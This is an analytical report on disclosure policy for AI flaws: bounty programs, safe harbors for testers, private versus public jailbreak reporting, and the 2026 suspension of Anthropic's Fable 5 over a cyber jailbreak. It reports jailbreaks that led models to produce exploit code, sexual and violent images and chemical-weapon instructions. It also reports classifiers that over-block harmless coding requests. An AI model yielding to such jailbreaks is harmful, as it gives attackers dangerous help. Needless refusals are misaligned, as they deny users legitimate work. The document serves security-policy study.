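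The same difficulty helps explain why companies' bounty programs exclude invented facts, even though these harm users directly. A bounty program works best when a tester can demonstrate a flaw and an engineer can remove it. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behavior "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and usually need broader research. It accepted reports of these problems through a separate channel but paid nothing for them. Anthropic was more optimistic that safeguards would improve with attention, and it expanded its bounty program to cover them.

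A company may still fix a flaw that its policy leaves out. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it fixed one that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection. Companies may also find flaws through their own testing. The policies are better evidence of what companies invite outsiders to report than of what they fix.

By 2025, bounty programs redirected fairly little of what ordinary users share. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports of such problems under their policies. The incident records rely heavily on news stories, so they probably overstate the share of faults that attract headlines. Still, a user who caught a chatbot inventing a court case had little chance of being paid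 for reporting it privately, and could post a screenshot without losing any money.

Bounties could change behavior more if developers offered them for a wider range of flaws. A bounty pays testers for some of the benefit they bring to others, so it can attract people who would not otherwise have tested a chatbot. Searchers in the price models receive no such payment. Of the 33 programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for comparable software flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

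A developer can't easily use these payments to keep a jailbreak secret forever, because someone else may soon find a similar one and post it. Silence is therefore most useful to a developer that intends to fix the flaw soon or believes hardly anyone else could find it. Among the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 56 percent had a section on disclosure, where a developer would naturally say whether finders could publish.

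### Protecting people who test in good faith

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in the public interest (a "legal safe harbor") and not to suspend their accounts for the research (a "technical safe harbor"). Both promises would cover any behavior that a company's usage policy normally forbids, including jailbreaks and hateful or misleading answers.

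The threat of a lawsuit comes mainly from two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without permission, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical protections for copyrighted work. Lawyers disagree about how such laws apply to a cleverly worded prompt. But researchers had some reason to worry, because OpenAI had already asked a court to dismiss a New York Times lawsuit partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its model.

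To be protected, testers would have to report faults promptly, respect other people's privacy and avoid damaging the system. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publication would break the law. These conditions extend coordinated disclosure, which security researchers already practice, to what an AI system writes or draws.

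Under the proposal, testers would have to justify their conduct afterward, and anyone who had broken the conditions would lose the protection. This addresses the objection that a fraudster could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues wanted someone other than the company to judge testers' conduct, because Anthropic and Meta had reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. A company that dislikes a finding has an interest in deciding that the tester acted in bad faith.

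Suspensions are harder to deal with because a developer has to react to suspicious requests before it knows who sent them. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Companies unwilling to give up that much control could at least give reasons for suspensions, hear appeals and restore the accounts of genuine researchers.

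No company can promise protection from criminal law. In some places, making certain images is a crime, even to test whether a system will produce them. Outsiders therefore can't safely check for some of the worst things an image generator might do unless governments also give them permission.

OpenAI partly adopted the proposal after seeing an early draft. It extended its safe harbor, which had covered traditional security research, to "academic model safety research", although the limits remained unclear. By August 2025, according to Piao and colleagues, two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI flaws had a safe harbor clause, compared with 18 percent of those that didn't. These figures imply that about one in five of all the companies offered some protection. The clauses may not help people who share jailbreaks, since most policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them.

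Even full adoption would help researchers more than ordinary users. Protection depends on reporting the fault and waiting 90 days, and someone who posts a chatbot's funny answer the same afternoon has done neither. If developers enforced these conditions strictly, the public would learn of the protected findings late and mostly through experts, and the quick, informal sharing that resembles talk about prices would still be against the rules.

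### Keeping the jailbreak private and the result public

The case for private reporting is strongest for a jailbreak that works on many dangerous requests and takes no skill to copy. If its finder posts it, thousands of people can use it before the developer reacts. A private report may let the developer block it before anyone misuses it, and users who have never heard of the jailbreak also get the safer system.

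But private reporting also gives developers less reason to fix a fault, because they risk losing few users over one they expect to stay secret. A deadline for publication restores some of that incentive, as it seems to in ordinary software. For AI systems, the deadline has to be a fixed date, because a finder who waited until the developer had ruled out every version of a jailbreak might wait forever.

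The formula for users who want opposite things gives a rough idea of what secrecy costs. Suppose that, as in one of the earlier examples, 20 percent of users respond to news of jailbreaks by choosing the safer system and 10 percent by choosing the laxer one. Secrecy might halve both numbers. Alternatively, testers might publish how well each system resisted but withhold the working prompts, which could put off half of the people who wanted to use them without affecting anyone else:

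| What users hear | Choose the safer system | Choose the laxer system | Average skimping, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results and working prompts | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Half as much news | 10% | 5% | 95% |
| Results without the prompts | 20% | 5% | 86% |

Secrecy does more damage when the news is about invented facts, which almost nobody wants. If 30 percent of users would choose the safer system and none the laxer one, halving the amount of news raises average skimping from 72 to 86 percent of the maximum. When at least as many users want the laxer system as the safer one, secrecy does no damage, because publicity wasn't making developers any safer. These numbers are hypothetical and reflect only the pressure from users. They leave out the fraud that a published prompt might enable, which is another reason to withhold it.

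When a tester publishes results without prompts, readers have to trust the tester. They can't check a jailbreak they haven't seen, whereas anyone can repeat a question that made a chatbot invent a source. A developer could dismiss the result as exaggerated, and a tester who sells security services could exaggerate it. Such results would be more believable if an independent organization received the prompts in confidence and repeated the tests.

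Reporting a jailbreak to only one company may also leave others exposed. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers at the security company Mindgard found that a ChatGPT jailbreak also worked on Grok. The simple prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content, yet Grok produced images of nude women and bloody body parts. If the researchers had told only OpenAI, Grok's developer might not have known about the flaw. Readers of the article had little reason to prefer either system, since both had failed, but the coverage put both developers under pressure at once.

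Many AI apps run on another company's model, so an app's maker may receive a report about a fault that only the model's developer can repair. Users may not know which model the app runs on. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers either forward such reports or say whose models they use, so that people can report faults to the right company. They also mention proposals for a standard report format that would cover bias and misuse as well as security. If developers shared these reports, a fault found in one system could lead to repairs in several, but users would still need published results to tell which developers had made the repairs.

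## What made Anthropic act in the Fable 5 case of June 2026?

In June 2026, Amazon privately told Anthropic about a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic withdrew the model from all users within days and later restored it with a new safeguard against the reported technique. Users had little to do with either decision, and most probably first heard of the jailbreak when the model was withdrawn.

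### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which trusted organizations use the company's strongest models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

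Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and that the matter reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that other developers' most advanced models worried him too.

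On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier warning and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. an export-control order arrived. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

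Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Two accounts of how serious the jailbreak was

Officials said the jailbreak gave users dangerous help with cyberattacks, but they did not publish the order or their evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day as the order, objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described its evidence only verbally.

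Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

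If those tests were sound, the reported answers gave an attacker nothing she couldn't have got elsewhere. But the tests covered only the answers Amazon's researchers had obtained. Officials may have worried about what the same technique would produce on harder targets, since Fable 5 runs on a much more capable model than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic replied that the technique hadn't exposed any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

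Amazon's finding revealed a gap in the safeguards, because developing exploits was on the list Anthropic later published of what Fable 5 should refuse to do. Anthropic called the result a borderline case involving routine defensive work. But its 12 June statement had mentioned only the software flaws, not the exploit code, which made the finding sound milder than Anthropic's later account did.

Several outside experts took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and concluded, "It's not a jailbreak", as Ma (2026) reports in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*. She thought the researchers had asked for things that people who defend computer systems need. Her opinion carries weight because she had seen the evidence, though Anthropic chose to show it to her. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had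 used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. That supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 added little, but it also raises concern about the weaker models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, called the Fable 5 finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" but argued that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for several developers.

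Press accounts suggested that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had warned when it launched Fable 5 that such safeguards were probably impossible, and many security experts agree. If a government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would have to withdraw all the leading models.

### Earlier disputes with the administration

The order applied only to Anthropic's models, even though GPT-5.5 could apparently do the same things. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that nobody outside the government knew why and some people suspected the government was targeting the company.

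Anthropic and the Trump administration had clashed before. In October 2025, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favor it. Anthropic then lost its Pentagon contract in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. After that, the administration labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business before.

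Anthropic and the government had a separate quarrel over Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them foreign, that would get access to its Mythos model, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. According to Washington Post reporting summarized by Herrera and Nolan, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

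The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's finding may have given officials a reason to do what some of them already wanted. The finding still seems to have mattered, because the administration first demanded that the jailbreak be fixed, and Anthropic's eventual repair addressed it.

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs an export license. The department had used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to particular Chinese buyers, but never to keep every foreigner from using a product. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic was already challenging the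 supply-chain label in court, but it complied with this order at once, while saying publicly that the order was a mistake.

### The repair and what it cost

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. These requests form a "safety margin", so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches material in the margin and not the most dangerous help. Anthropic had given Fable 5 a larger margin than any of its earlier models, and many users had complained that the model blocked too much.

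During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests made during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more, so outsiders can't weigh these mistaken blocks against the added protection.

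By Anthropic's account, the repair's benefit was small, since attackers could get the same help from other models. Without the order, Anthropic would have had little reason to annoy its programmers for that. This is the best evidence that it made the repair because of the order and not because of the finding. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic regularly updates its classifiers. The order came no more than three days after Amazon's discovery, so we can't know how Anthropic would have handled a private report if nobody had told the government.

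Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who had noticed X's new terms, also claimed publicly to have bypassed Fable 5. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the company denied the posts proved a real jailbreak. Anthropic played down both this claim and the finding that had reached the Treasury Secretary, but it announced a new classifier only for the latter. The comparison is rough, because Pliny's claim may not have needed a repair, and Anthropic could have made one without announcing it.

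Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale, as could the risk that officials would switch off its models again. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The threat of penalties then made Anthropic withdraw it.

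Fear of losing customers may have encouraged Anthropic to settle. Its best public model was unavailable for more than two weeks while OpenAI and Google kept selling theirs. But any customers who left would have done so because they couldn't use Fable 5, not because they thought it unsafe. The risk of losing them gave Anthropic a reason to get the model back quickly on almost any terms the government would accept.

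### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Part of the trouble, Anthropic argued, was that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version at the start of July, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores them on four criteria:

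| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

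The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from "informational" to "critical". Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor can raise the final level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it.

If a jailbreak gives attackers no new capability, the assessor stops there and rates it informational. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. Before other tools could find Log4Shell, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

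If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero too. Anthropic was therefore proposing a standard under which the jailbreak that led to the shutdown of its models would have needed no urgent response. The standard may still be sensible, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in it. The standard might not have settled the argument in June, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain itself. But officials would at least have been under pressure to name something attackers could do with Fable 5 and not with GPT-5.5.

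Because discoverability is one of the criteria, sharing a jailbreak raises its danger rating. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 3 for ease. If its finder reports it privately and tells nobody else, it scores 0 for discoverability and 8 in total. If she posts it on a forum, its discoverability score rises to 4 and its total to 12, although the model's behavior has not changed.

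A developer that follows the scale will repair a posted jailbreak sooner than an identical one that its finder keeps private. Posting would therefore speed up repairs even if no reader considered leaving, so a quick repair after a viral post would be even weaker evidence that users discipline developers.

The draft may also underrate some private reports. It gives full marks for discoverability to a jailbreak that is very easy to find, but none to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Many jailbreaks could fit both descriptions, and the reporter's silence does not stop a fraudster from finding the same trick the next day.

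By November, five months after the order, the industry was still discussing a proposal for rating jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had put forward its own CVSS-style rating, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. The article's headline lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three criteria in Anthropic's draft. It doesn't mention discoverability, although a headline might leave something out.

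Most of what ordinary users share would fall outside Anthropic's draft. The draft doesn't cover a chatbot that invents a court case or flatters its users, and Anthropic excludes most fraud and scams from the classifiers it protects.

### A more open way to report jailbreaks

Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne, a website through which companies receive reports of security flaws. Anyone can use it to submit a jailbreak that gets help with cyberattacks from Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found it unusually open. Researchers aren't paid, but they don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, they can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

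Anthropic's program for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has much tighter rules. It pays researchers, but they must apply to join, and they need the company's consent to discuss a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference. After the government suspended Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, Anthropic needed to show that it handled such reports well, but it had faced no such pressure over biology.

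Anthropic announced the HackerOne program in the same post as the model's return, which supports the view that it acted under pressure. There is also a more innocent explanation for why it treated cyber and biological jailbreaks differently. Security researchers have published software flaws for decades, and defenders can use what they learn, whereas a published method for getting help with a biological weapon would be useful mainly to people who want one. Pressure could explain the timing of the cyber program, and this difference could explain why Anthropic didn't open the biological one.

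### How little depended on users

The case clearly met only the first of the five conditions for shared findings to discipline a developer, which is that somebody looks for faults. Even then, the searcher, Amazon, was nothing like a shopper comparing prices. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, offered Claude models through its cloud service, and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Its chief executive could raise a technical finding with the Treasury Secretary the same day he mentioned it to the White House.

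The finding reached officials who could ban the product, so it didn't have to reach other users. Nobody had to compare Fable 5 with a rival or want a safer model for Anthropic to act. The users who had complained wanted fewer blocked requests, but the repair caused more requests to be blocked.

News that the government had pulled Fable 5 may even have misled people who did want to compare models, by suggesting that its safeguards were weaker than others'. At the end of July, FAR.AI published the results of attacking four leading models under the same conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, but Anthropic says that government testers had also found its earlier safeguards extremely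 strong. Officials could still reasonably worry more about a very capable model with strong safeguards than about a model with weak safeguards that can do less harm.

The price models fit this case in one respect. In those models, captive buyers pay less because a shop can't tell them from buyers who compare prices. Similarly, Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners, and the new classifier applied to everyone. But Anthropic and the government could treat large organizations separately, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 five days before the public regained access to Fable 5.

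Anthropic's best response was a repair, because advertising or waiting for the story to fade, as a developer facing angry users might, would not have lifted the order. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most advanced models and safeguards, prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The government will hear about future faults sooner as a result, but the promises don't require anyone to tell users.

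Other developers may instead have learned to share less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that unpredictable orders could lead AI companies to keep more models to themselves and tell the government less about their models' weaknesses. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked that the company had "snitched". A company that finds a jailbreak in a partner's model may now be more careful about whom it tells.

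Less prominent testers can struggle to get a developer's attention. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of dangerous request, and attached partly redacted evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.
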